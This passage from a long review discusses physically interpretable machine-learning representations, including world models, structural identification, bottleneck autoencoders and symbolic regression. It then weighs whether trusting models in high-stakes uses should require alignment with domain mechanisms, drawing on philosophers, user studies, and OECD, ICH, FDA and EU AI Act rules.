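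They built several versions, and the one they recommend trains in three stages. First, a vision encoder learns to compress images and a decoder to rebuild them. The compressed code z is discrete, which means that the network replaces each 64-number vector with the nearest of 512 learned vectors. Mao and colleagues then freeze this encoder and train a second one to turn z into a short list z\* of quantities such as position and angle. This stage minimises

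λ₁‖z\* − μ̂‖² + λ₂‖z − D_p(z\*)‖²

where μ̂ is the average of 50 values drawn from the rough label, and D_p is a decoder that rebuilds z from z\*. In the last stage, they freeze both encoders and fit the constants θ in

ẑ\*(t+2) = φ(z\*(t), z\*(t+1), a; θ)

The function φ is the known equation of motion, and a is the machine's action. Two successive positions are enough to calculate speed. Depending on the system, θ contains 4 to 10 constants, and training adjusts them until predicted states match later labels.

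The weak labels come from adding noise to the true states. On a track five metres long, a noise level of 10% gives an interval half a metre wide. If the true position is 1.00 m, the interval might be centred at 1.15 m. The 50 values then fall between 0.90 and 1.40 m, and the network learns from an average near 1.15 m. The shift is random and equally likely in either direction, so the errors cancel over many similar images. Real sensors often have a constant offset, which doesn't cancel. A network trained on readings from a GPS receiver that always reads a metre too far east would learn that offset as part of the position.

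The test systems were Cart Pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole; Lunar Lander, a simulated landing craft; and Donkey Car, a platform for racing small self-driving cars. Each had 60,000 recorded runs. The table gives the mean squared error of the recovered states at three levels of label noise. In the one-stage versions, a single encoder learns to rebuild the image and match the labels at the same time.

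| Version | Donkey Car: 0% | 5% | 10% | Lunar Lander: 0% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, continuous | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| One stage, discrete | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Two stages, continuous | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Two stages, discrete | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The two-stage discrete version had the lowest error in five of the six columns. The errors are distances from the average of the noisy labels rather than from the true state, which probably makes them too high, since on new images the label noise adds to the encoder's own error. They also combine quantities with different units, so they are more useful for ranking the versions than for judging how far off a position is.

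Mao and colleagues plot error curves for predictions up to 30 steps ahead but don't give numbers. On Donkey Car, the two-stage discrete version had the lowest error among the two-stage methods, while the errors of two ordinary sequence models, an LSTM and a transformer, grew rapidly. The one-stage continuous version did about as well as the best two-stage methods. PIWM also beat two earlier methods that learn their own dynamics, even when those methods used PIWM's representation, which suggests that the equations account for a good part of the advantage.

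A model given the right equations should beat one that has to learn them, so a harder test is to give it slightly wrong equations. Donkey Car comes closest to this test, because its equations approximate the car as a bicycle. But its true constants are unknown, so the evidence that PIWM recovers a system's real constants has to come from the other two systems. Mao and colleagues also report no test for leakage. The second term of the objective encourages leakage in z\*, because D_p has to rebuild the whole image code from a few physical quantities.

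### When the sensors can't determine the quantity

A coordinate can have the right name, unit and equations and still be badly wrong, because the measurements may not determine its value. Engineers call a quantity observable if the measurements do determine its value. For example, in *Deep Bayesian Filtering for Nonlinear Structural System Identification*, Liu, Vlachas and Chatzi (2026) simulated a two-storey steel frame in an earthquake, with five sensors that record only acceleration, and trained two models to infer how far the frame moves.

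Displacement is acceleration integrated twice, and each integration adds an unknown constant:

d(t) = d₀ + v₀t + ∫₀ᵗ ∫₀ˢ a(r) dr ds

A floor that sways around its resting place has the same accelerations as one that also drifts at a steady two centimetres per second. Acceleration data cannot distinguish them without further knowledge of the structure.

One of the two models learns the frame's stiffness from data. Its displacement estimates had a normalised error of 20.6, which fell to 0.41 after Liu and colleagues filtered out motion slower than one cycle per second from both the estimated and true displacements. The model had therefore captured the shaking, but its estimated position drifted slowly. The other model uses a fixed stiffness from an engineering model of the frame, and its error was 0.27 before filtering and 0.25 after.

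Stiffness stops the drift because it pushes a displaced floor back. The frame's lowest natural frequency is 3.9 Hz. For a simple spring with that frequency, each metre of displacement causes an acceleration of (2π × 3.9)², or about 600 m/s², towards the resting position. An offset of one centimetre would therefore add 6 m/s² to the predicted acceleration, and the mismatch with the sensor readings would show immediately. In the model with learned stiffness, displacement could drift with almost no effect on the predicted acceleration.

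So the missing information came from the engineering model, and the displacement estimate is only as reliable as that model. If damage has changed the real stiffness, the estimate will be steady but wrong. The correction is also limited for slow movement, which made up at most 3% of the displacement's energy in this test. But a permanent lean after an earthquake is slow movement, and an inspector would want to know about it.

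### Small bottlenecks without labels

Some researchers supply no labels and hope that a narrow enough representation will have room only for the essential variables. The best-known early example is SciNet, which Raban Iten and colleagues published in 2020. Its encoder compresses a series of observations into a few numbers. Its decoder takes these numbers and a question, such as where a pendulum will be at time t, and outputs an answer. Training minimises the error in the answers and penalises dependence between the numbers.

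SciNet encoded the positions of a damped pendulum in three numbers. One represented the spring constant, another represented the damping, and the third stayed almost constant. In another test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and encoded them as combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Iten and colleagues had allowed each number to change only by a fixed amount per time step. This constraint suits angles seen from the Sun, which advance steadily, but not angles seen from Earth.

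That restriction was largely responsible for the result, because unlabeled data can't determine the factors without further assumptions. *The Physics of Machine Learning* (2021) warns that an autoencoder with two latent variables, trained on an oscillator, will not generally encode the mass in one and the spring constant in the other. No method could separate the two using only the motion of a freely swinging oscillator, because they affect that motion only through their ratio.

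Sometimes a learned representation matches the physical variables only after a change of coordinates. *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026) trained plain autoencoders on data about aircraft wings. The latent coordinates differed between training runs, but in the simplest case they were almost exactly a linear function of the physical variables, plus a constant. In a harder case, they correlated more strongly with drag than with wing thickness, which the researchers had varied to generate the data. The autoencoders had only a few latent variables, and the study did not establish whether the result holds for larger ones.

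Zhang and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition*, explicitly assume that the variables people find natural describe the system accurately, follow simple equations and change smoothly. Their network, TIDE, learns from videos, with a penalty on rapid changes in its latent variables from frame to frame. It also estimates how many variables are needed to describe a system. For a pendulum on an elastic arm, it estimated 6.00, the correct number, while an earlier method estimated 4.46.

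Requiring smoothness narrows the choice of variables but doesn't fully determine it, because the sum of two smooth quantities is also smooth. Zhang and Lipson checked TIDE's variables by searching for formulas that express them in terms of the standard ones, which is possible only if the standard variables are already known. Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* rates the states found by the earlier method as strongly interpretable, while Zhang and Lipson write that the method struggles to produce variables with physical significance.

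A less ambitious aim is to separate physical regimes. In *Physically Interpretable Representation Learning with Gaussian Mixture Variational AutoEncoder (GM-VAE)*, Fan, Cutforth and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder whose representation forms clusters, such as separate clusters for combustion images in which the fuel ignited and those in which it didn't. They supplied no regime labels, but they chose the number of clusters to match the regimes they expected. They also tested whether known quantities such as pressure vary smoothly between neighbouring points in the representation. A representation can pass that test even if every coordinate mixes pressure with other factors.

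### Extracting formulas from structured networks

Researchers can sometimes replace parts of a neural network with formulas if those parts correspond to parts of a physical theory. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained graph neural networks on simulated particles. For each pair of particles, the network computes a list of numbers, called a message. It adds up the messages each particle receives and uses the sum to predict that particle's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, with forces in place of messages.

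Cranmer and colleagues also penalised long messages, so that each had only as many active numbers as a force has components. Because the network adds the messages before using them, they have to add up as forces do, which makes them a linear map of the true forces. The messages may therefore be rotated or stretched relative to the true forces, but they preserve the form of the law. Symbolic regression on the messages recovered several of the force laws in the simulations. On dark matter data, the extracted formula predicted cases outside the training range better than the network it came from.

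In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues, including Cranmer, applied the method to about 30 years of motion of the Sun, planets and larger moons, treating the masses as unknown. Symbolic regression returned Newton's law of gravity, whereas it had given a different formula for each sample of predictions from Vafa and colleagues' transformer. But Lemos and colleagues had built in Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction, so they still had to find how the force depends on the masses and the distance.

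The method therefore needs a scientist who knows the form of the theory but lacks one piece of it. If the real interaction involved three bodies at once, messages between pairs would be the wrong structure, but the search would still return a formula. Liu and colleagues add that formulas chosen mainly for fit may violate known physical constraints. Related methods that select terms from a prepared list can find only laws that can be written with those terms. Fan and colleagues argue that even a short formula needs a link to conservation laws or mechanisms before it counts as an explanation.

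### The cost in accuracy

*Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (Spielman and Zwolak, 2026) uses photographs of ultracold atoms to test the common assumption that an interpretable model must be less accurate. In one task, a simple linear-algebra method removed the interference patterns left by dust and other imperfections almost as well as a deep network. The simple method describes the background as a weighted sum of 24 typical patterns, which a physicist can look at one by one. The network reached its slightly lower error after Spielman and Zwolak had tried more than 100 settings. They chose those settings by the same validation error that they report and set no separate test images aside, so even the small gain may be partly luck.

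The other task is to classify dips in the gas's density as one of three types, including vortices. For the interpretable model, Spielman and Zwolak fitted a standard curve to each dip and used the curve's depth, width and similar parameters as inputs. The model is the same additive type as Caruana's pneumonia model. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the three types.

| Model | Average accuracy over the three types |
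|---|---|
| Simple image network, mean of 10 runs | 78.3% |
| Specialised image network, best run | 87.0% |
| Interpretable model | 92.2% |
| Interpretable model, with extra vortex examples | 94.3% |

The interpretable model clearly outperformed the networks, but the comparison favored it. The labels came from an earlier classifier that used the same kind of fitted parameters, so the interpretable model received nearly the same information that had determined the labels, while the networks had to infer it from pixels. The networks were also not fully tuned, and at most 27 of the test images showed vortices. The background task is the fairer comparison because both methods used the same images and error measure. The complex model did only slightly better on that task.

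Building in meaning lowers accuracy when it excludes something the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* reports that restricting a model to its concepts can substantially degrade its performance. In the orbit experiments, the network that represented force best gave less accurate forecasts. PIWM shows a smaller loss. Mao and colleagues fed its reconstructed images to the program that steers each machine and counted how often the program chose the right action. With exact labels on Lunar Lander, the program chose correctly 91.5% of the time using the version with the best state recovery, and 93.0% using the one-stage continuous version. They call the loss in control performance minimal, but measuring it would require the program's score on the original images, which they don't report.

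The results for the steel frame were mixed. The model with fixed stiffness recovered displacement far better, but its forecasts of acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead had an error of 0.068, compared with 0.049 for the model that learned its stiffness. Over 1.8 seconds, the two had about the same error. Liu and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled comparison, and the model with fixed stiffness benefited from more prior physics and finer time steps. The vibrations it forecast also died away too fast. Its learned part had added friction, which raised the damping of the main vibrations from 0.1% or 0.2% in the engineering model to between 1% and 3%.

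In another experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the frame's properties and compared how well models reconstructed the measured accelerations. Adding physical structure to an otherwise similar model reduced the error from 0.050 to 0.034. A third model, which had no physical structure in its main coordinates but updated its estimates with a classical filtering algorithm, had an error of 0.017. All three did about equally well on typical stretches of data but differed on the difficult ones. The error exceeded 0.05 on 10.8% of stretches for the model without physics, 7.9% for the one with physics and 0.5% for the one with the filter.

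## Whether safe reliance requires alignment with domain knowledge

Giving a representation physical meaning requires labels, equations and expert time, and sometimes makes the model less accurate. A regulator could still require it by barring a model from high-risk decisions until its developers had shown that its latent factors correspond to known quantities or mechanisms. Supporters of such a requirement argue that aligned models are more reliable in unfamiliar conditions, that experts can catch their errors, and that the people affected can challenge their results.

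Requiring alignment with domain knowledge is a stronger demand than requiring a readable model or an explanation of each output. A short list of rules can provide both without matching any mechanism. For example, a rule that predicts more arrests among people under 21 is easy to read but leaves out whatever causes the arrests.

### Known mechanisms in new conditions

Vinuesa and colleagues want engineers and regulators to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

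1. Established mechanisms hold in conditions that the training data do not include.
2. A model that follows those mechanisms will therefore tend to be right in such conditions too.
3. Some high-risk decisions arise in conditions on which nobody can test the model beforehand.
4. People should therefore make sure that a model follows the mechanisms before they rely on it for such decisions.

One article proposes comparing a model's explanations with conservation laws and scaling relations, checking how the explanations change when conditions shift, and treating inconsistent explanations as a sign of uncertainty. It predicts that these checks will reveal some faults before ordinary scores do, but it does not test them.

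The first premise is safer to assume in physics than in biology, because gravity works the same way around every star, whereas a mechanism of toxicity found in rats may not exist in humans.

The second premise is easier to challenge because nobody can directly observe that a model follows a mechanism. Researchers can only observe that latent factors match known quantities in the cases they have, and this match can fail in other cases, just as accuracy can. On TC-Bench, the match weakened for intense cyclones, so certifying a model based on moderate storms would have been misleading about the intense ones, which matter most.

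This reply weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because finding a mismatch is still useful. If a network's diagnosis depends on the letters at the edge of an X-ray, we can predict that the network will fail at a hospital that uses different letters. A network that relies on the lungs may still fail there, but one likely cause of failure has been ruled out.

Researchers can also repeat the check in the new conditions when the physical quantity is easier to measure than the outcome. An equation built into a model keeps its form outside the training data, whereas a match found after training may not hold there. The equation must still be correct in the new conditions, which it might not be for the steel frame, since an earthquake might have changed its stiffness.

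### Experts as a safeguard

Another argument starts from the people who supervise a model:

1. Every model makes errors, and someone should catch the dangerous ones before they do harm.
2. Experts can recognise an error only in terms they understand, such as a pressure or a dose.
3. A model for high-risk use should therefore work in those terms.

Experiments with users give reason to doubt that making a model's workings visible is enough for safe reliance. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four randomised experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions, and the formula used either two or eight features of the apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices,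 so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants.

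The experiment tested error detection with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people departed from the prediction.

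Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

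These participants were laypeople pricing apartments, and doctors might do better with scans. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 randomised study in which 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Their accuracy without AI was 73%. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models, for example by making one diagnose pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over. Predictions from biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps showing which pixels influenced the prediction reduced the loss to 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

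Heat maps don't use medical concepts, so they are a poor test of the second premise. Tirtha Chanda and colleagues ran a better test in 2024 with a skin cancer model that explains its diagnoses through the visual signs dermatologists use. AI predictions improved the accuracy of the 116 dermatologists in the study. Adding the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further, but it made the dermatologists more confident and more trusting of the model. More trust without better judgement could make errors harder to catch.

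All these studies tested people checking one prediction at a time. Experts can also inspect a model before anyone uses it, and there is better evidence that this helps. The doctors who found the rule linking asthma to lower risk did so by reading the model itself, not by checking its predictions patient by patient. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives another example, from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid using records that included cable accounts from the 1890s and free-text repair tickets. Rudin recalls that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results let the team find faulty data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more.

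The argument therefore supports having experts audit a model in terms they understand. It gives much less support to the idea that displaying familiar quantities will let a forecaster or doctor catch errors in the few minutes they have for each case.

### Reasons that people can challenge

The argument from accountability concerns the people who bear the consequences:

1. An institution that makes a decision that could seriously harm people owes them reasons they can challenge.
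2. A good average score contains nothing about their own case.
3. To challenge a reason, people or their advisers must be able to compare it with something they recognise, such as a measurement or a known mechanism.
4. A model behind such a decision should therefore work with recognisable quantities and mechanisms.

Vinuesa and colleagues make a related point about liability. After an aircraft accident, investigators can usually trace the failure to its cause, which helps determine who is liable. They can't identify the cause if they can trace the failure only to a learned representation made up of 512 unnamed numbers.

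People can challenge a decision without knowing the mechanism. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses more than 130 inputs, and typing errors seem to be common. If each input had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) would contain at least one error. A defendant can challenge a wrong entry without any theory of crime. People can also argue that a score was not tested on anyone like them.

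An explanation in familiar terms can lead someone to challenge the wrong factor. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simpler formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the simpler formula could use race even if COMPAS did not. Someone who relied on the simpler formula might then challenge a factor that played no direct part in the score. A latent factor labelled "pressure" creates the same risk if the model's output does not depend on it.

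Accountability requires accurate records and explanations faithful to the model. It requires alignment with an established mechanism only where people can't check the decision in any other way. In an emergency, people may not be able to use even a good explanation at the time. A family deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane can't examine how the forecast model produced its prediction, although a public inquiry could later.

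### The case for tested reliability

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required the kind of explanation that critics now demand from AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it works. Evidence that these drugs helped patients justified their use, and London thinks the same kind of evidence can justify using an opaque diagnostic model.

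London adds that plausible theories of disease have often misled doctors. In one well-known case, doctors reasoned that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would save lives, because such beats after a heart attack predict sudden death. When a large US trial tested two of the drugs, 63 of 755 treated patients died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, so they would have passed a check on the supposed mechanism.

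In 2021, Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma based a similar position on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer does not know how the process works. They list four kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable: formal verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and failed use, and expert knowledge. They also argue that explaining one algorithm with another only moves the question of trust to the second one.

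Their position is less permissive than it may sound, because expert knowledge is on their list. A doctor's judgement that an output makes no medical sense therefore counts against the algorithm. They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it, since a reliable diagnosis does not settle whether to operate on a patient who would prefer not to have surgery.

Tests for alignment are less mature than tests of accuracy, which also supports this view. For example, random dictionaries can match known concepts about as well as trained ones. Delaying the use of a model can also do harm. If a model forecasts hurricane tracks better than the alternatives, forecasters who set it aside until someone understands its internal variables will issue worse warnings in the meantime.

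### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She defines an interpretable model as one whose form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or obeys what is known about the domain, such as a physical constraint or a rule that risk must rise with dose. A separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, it could replace that model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users don't know which ones.

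Rudin also disputes that opaque models are usually more accurate. On data from one Florida county, COMPAS had error rates similar to those of three short rules based on age, sex and number of past offences. During the 2018 California wildfires, a proprietary air quality model used by Google rated the air as good while other models showed dangerous pollution and people found ash on their cars. Rudin notes that outsiders will never find out why, because the model is secret.

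Rudin considers two possible laws. The first would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, weaker law would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Satellite images and atmospheric fields are much harder to handle with a few readable rules, and Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images. The first law, which would ban black-box models only where an interpretable model performs equally well, would also allow many of the models that London would allow. For example, it would not ban DeepMind's weather model, which has predicted storm tracks better than physics-based models that work in named quantities.

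Rudin does not require alignment with a mechanism either. The three rules for predicting arrests contain no mechanism. An expert can more easily notice when a readable model conflicts with domain knowledge, but a readable model can still be wrong.

### Whether tests can cover the conditions of use

London and Rudin disagree less about the value of accuracy than about how far to rely on measured accuracy. The case for also requiring a mechanism is weak if tests cover the conditions in which people will use a model, but if they don't, the model's accuracy was measured under different conditions from those of its use.

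Showing that a model rarely fails takes many tests. If a model fails in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one case in 10,000, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. The test cases must also resemble those in which people will use the model, since 30,000 scans from one hospital provide little evidence of how it will perform with scanners that hospital doesn't own.

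Weather services can meet this standard for tomorrow's temperature, because they compare forecasts with measurements at thousands of stations every day, but they can't meet it for a cyclone stronger than any on record. The comparison with drugs works best for cases like tomorrow's temperature. A drug trial is informative because later patients resemble those in the trial, and doctors are right to be more cautious with groups that trials excluded, such as pregnant women.

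Even someone who relies only on tests needs domain knowledge to decide whether the tests are relevant. Every new case differs from the tested ones in many ways, most of which don't matter. A chemist may know that one substitution in a molecule rarely changes its toxicity while another creates a group that reacts with DNA. Because this knowledge is about molecules, it can guide the choice of tests even if nobody knows what the model's latent factors represent.

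### What official rules ask for

Chemical regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. They use models called (Q)SARs, short for (quantitative) structure-activity relationships, which predict a property such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. The member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five requirements in the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004). A model should come with:

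- a defined endpoint, meaning the property it predicts
- an unambiguous algorithm
- a defined domain of applicability
- appropriate measures of fit, robustness and predictive power
- "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible"

An official note explains that regulators should not reject a model merely because it lacks an apparent mechanism. The aim is to make developers consider whether the model's inputs are linked to the predicted effect, and document any link they find.

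The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) turns these principles into checklists for regulators, with mechanistic plausibility as one item among many. Developers should state whether they chose the mechanism before building the model or inferred it afterwards. This distinction is useful because a plausible explanation is easier to find once the result is known. The framework is stricter about the domain of applicability. Assessors should normally disregard a prediction for a substance clearly outside it, however well the model scores elsewhere. The expert group found no scientific consensus on how to measure a model's predictive power on new substances, which is a problem for any position that relies on testing alone.

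The M7 guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators, covers impurities that might damage DNA. When an impurity lacks adequate laboratory data, M7 calls for two complementary (Q)SAR models, which use chemical structure to predict the result of a bacterial mutation test. One must use rules written by experts, and the other must be statistical. If neither raises an alert, the company needs no further test for mutagenicity. Experts can review unclear or conflicting predictions. M7 therefore requires one of the two models to use chemical knowledge, but it does not require the statistical model to have learned a mechanism.

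The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks mainly for evidence of performance. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies, defines a model's credibility as trust in its performance for a particular use. Companies first define the question, the model's role and the risk. They then plan how to establish credibility, carry out the plan, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate.

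Risk in this framework depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the draft's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks the fill level of vials of an injectable drug, but staff also measure a sample from each batch, which lowers the risk to medium.

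For high-risk models, the FDA may ask for details of the architecture, inputs, parameters and training data, along with results on independent test data. If people will work with the model, the evaluation should cover how well they perform together, which is sensible given the experiments on error detection. The FDA acknowledges in the draft that how a model reaches its conclusions may be difficult to understand. To address this, it proposes a fuller description of how the company developed the model rather than a mechanistic explanation.

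In mid-2026, the FDA's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still described this guidance as a draft. The page also listed ten principles for AI in drug development that the agency had published with the European Medicines Agency in January. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departure of the FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer had left the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

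The EU AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately (Article 13). It also requires human oversight and appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the AI system's role. None of these provisions requires the system's internal variables to match a known mechanism.

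The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk AI, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Many networks that read medical scans count as high-risk, but weather forecasting and chemical hazard assessment are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

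| Rule | Is a mechanism necessary? | Evidence of performance | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | Only "if possible" | Yes, within a defined domain | Agreed principles that regulators apply under their own laws |
| ICH M7 | No, but one of the two models must use expert rules | Yes, following the OECD principles | Guideline that drug regulators adopt |
| FDA draft | No | Yes, in proportion to risk | None, even when final |
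| EU AI Act | No | Yes, for high-risk systems | Binding |

### A toxicity model for a new chemical class

Suppose a company wants to make 200 related compounds built around a ring of atoms that no commercial chemical contains. It has a neural network, trained on 10,000 other compounds, that predicts whether a substance causes mutations in bacteria. The network is right for 90% of held-out compounds, but none of those compounds contains the ring. It predicts that the first new compound will not cause mutations.

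Someone who requires alignment would begin with the mechanism. Many mutagens are electrophiles, molecules that attract electrons and can form bonds with DNA. Researchers could look for a direction in the representation that tracks electrophilicity, then shift the representation along it to see whether the predicted toxicity changes. They could also use quantum chemistry to calculate the electrophilicity of the new compounds and check whether the direction still tracks it. This second check has the advantage of covering the new class without requiring toxicity data. But liver enzymes can turn a harmless compound into a reactive one, and a match with the original molecule's electrophilicity would not reveal that.

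A reliabilist would point out that the 90% figure doesn't show how well the network works on compounds with the new ring, and would ask for tests on those compounds. Suppose the company tests 30 of them in the laboratory, finds that three cause mutations, and sees that the network had flagged all three. This is weak evidence, because a network that catches only 37% of mutagens would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that the network catches at least 90% of mutagens, the company would need to see it catch 29 without a miss. If one compound in ten is a mutagen, that would mean testing about 290 compounds, more than the company plans to make. It would be cheaper to test every compound and not use the network for this decision.

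Rudin would ask whether a readable model does equally well. A list of structural alerts, molecular fragments that chemists associate with toxicity, might also reach 90%. A chemist could see that the list has no entry for the new ring, so the absence of an alert is no evidence of safety. The OECD framework warns that a model based on alerts may predict no effect simply because it has no information about a fragment. The neural network would give the same kind of answer for the new ring as for a familiar one, unless its developers had added a check for unfamiliar structures.

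Accountability depends on whether the factory workers who will handle the compound can challenge the decision. Their adviser could dispute a claim about electrophilicity by pointing to the liver enzymes. But the adviser could also dispute the 90% figure by pointing out that no test compound contained the ring, without knowing anything about the network's internal variables.

Under the OECD framework, an assessor would normally disregard the prediction if the ring put the compound outside the model's domain. If the compound were an impurity in a drug, M7 would call for a second, complementary model, and a structure unlike those in either model's training data would be a reason for expert review or a laboratory test. Under the FDA's approach, relying on the network alone would be high-risk, but the company could lower the risk by adding laboratory evidence. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties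 would probably not apply.

For the first compound, then, all these approaches favor a bacterial test, which is quick and cheap. They diverge when no such test exists. If the concern were a cancer that appears after 20 years of exposure, a reliabilist would have no relevant record and no quick way to obtain one. Evidence that the network tracks a known cause of cancer in the new class could then justify studying one compound before another, or limiting exposure in the meantime, but it would be a weak basis for declaring a compound safe.

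## Whether alignment with known science helps or hinders discovery

Requiring a model to match established science may make it safer to use, but established science is incomplete and sometimes wrong. A model that has to work with the variables scientists already use may be unable to find better ones.

Rewarding a model for matching accepted quantities, or rejecting it if it doesn't, penalises any departure from the textbook, whether it is a mistake or a possible discovery. The accepted quantities are also least likely to be the right ones in the fields where people most want help, such as research on diseases with no known cause.

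Gambhir and colleagues describe the drawback as a loss of adaptability, which is the range of data a model can fit. The Standard Model of particle physics, for example, assumes symmetries of space and time that the universe as a whole doesn't have, so it can't fully fit cosmological data. By contrast, a table that stores every past observation can fit any dataset, but it explains nothing and can't predict new cases.

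### Heat as a fluid

In the late 18th century, many chemists explained heat as caloric, a weightless fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones and cannot be created or destroyed. The idea worked well in their usual experiments. If a kilogram of water at 80 °C mixes with a kilogram at 20 °C, the hot water loses as much caloric as the cold water gains, and both end up at 50 °C. A network trained on such experiments might well have had a direction corresponding to caloric, which a probe would have found.

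In 1798, Count Rumford, who supervised cannon-making in Munich, reported that a blunt borer turning against a brass cannon had boiled water in two and a half hours. The heat kept coming for as long as horses turned the borer, although a body should hold only a limited amount of fluid. Physicists eventually replaced caloric with internal energy U, which changes according to

ΔU = Q + W

where Q is the heat that flows into a body and W the work done on it. Almost no work is done when water mixes, so heat seems to be conserved. Friction does work, and the body warms without any heat flowing in from elsewhere. A model forced to conserve heat would have been right about the mixtures and wrong about the cannon.

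The same history also limits the objection. Physicists gave up the theory that a body contains a fixed stock of heat, but they kept temperature, pressure, volume and most measurements of heat flow. Requiring a model to represent measured quantities is therefore less likely to block a discovery than requiring it to obey a particular theory of how those quantities are related. Fitting a probe after training doesn't constrain the model.

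A constrained model can help reveal missing science. Gambhir and colleagues suggest comparing it with a more adaptable model on the same test data. If the adaptable model predicts better, the accepted account may be incomplete, as it would have been in the cannon example. But the adaptable model may also have found a shortcut, so its better predictions are only a reason to investigate.

### Evidence from outside the model

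A scientist may not need to understand a model's variables to learn from it. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is link uncertainty, her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting the two, rather than the model's opacity.

Her first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated, which shows that mild preferences could segregate a city. Knowing the order in which the coins moved would not have shown whether they do so in real cities, but later studies of real populations provided some evidence that they do.

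Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises melanoma from photographs of skin, and doctors have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, probably because doctors screen for it at routine check-ups, which suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The third guesses sexual orientation from faces. Given five photographs of each person in a pair, it picked out the gay person 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles. Sullivan concludes that scientists can learn most from the melanoma network and least from the face network.

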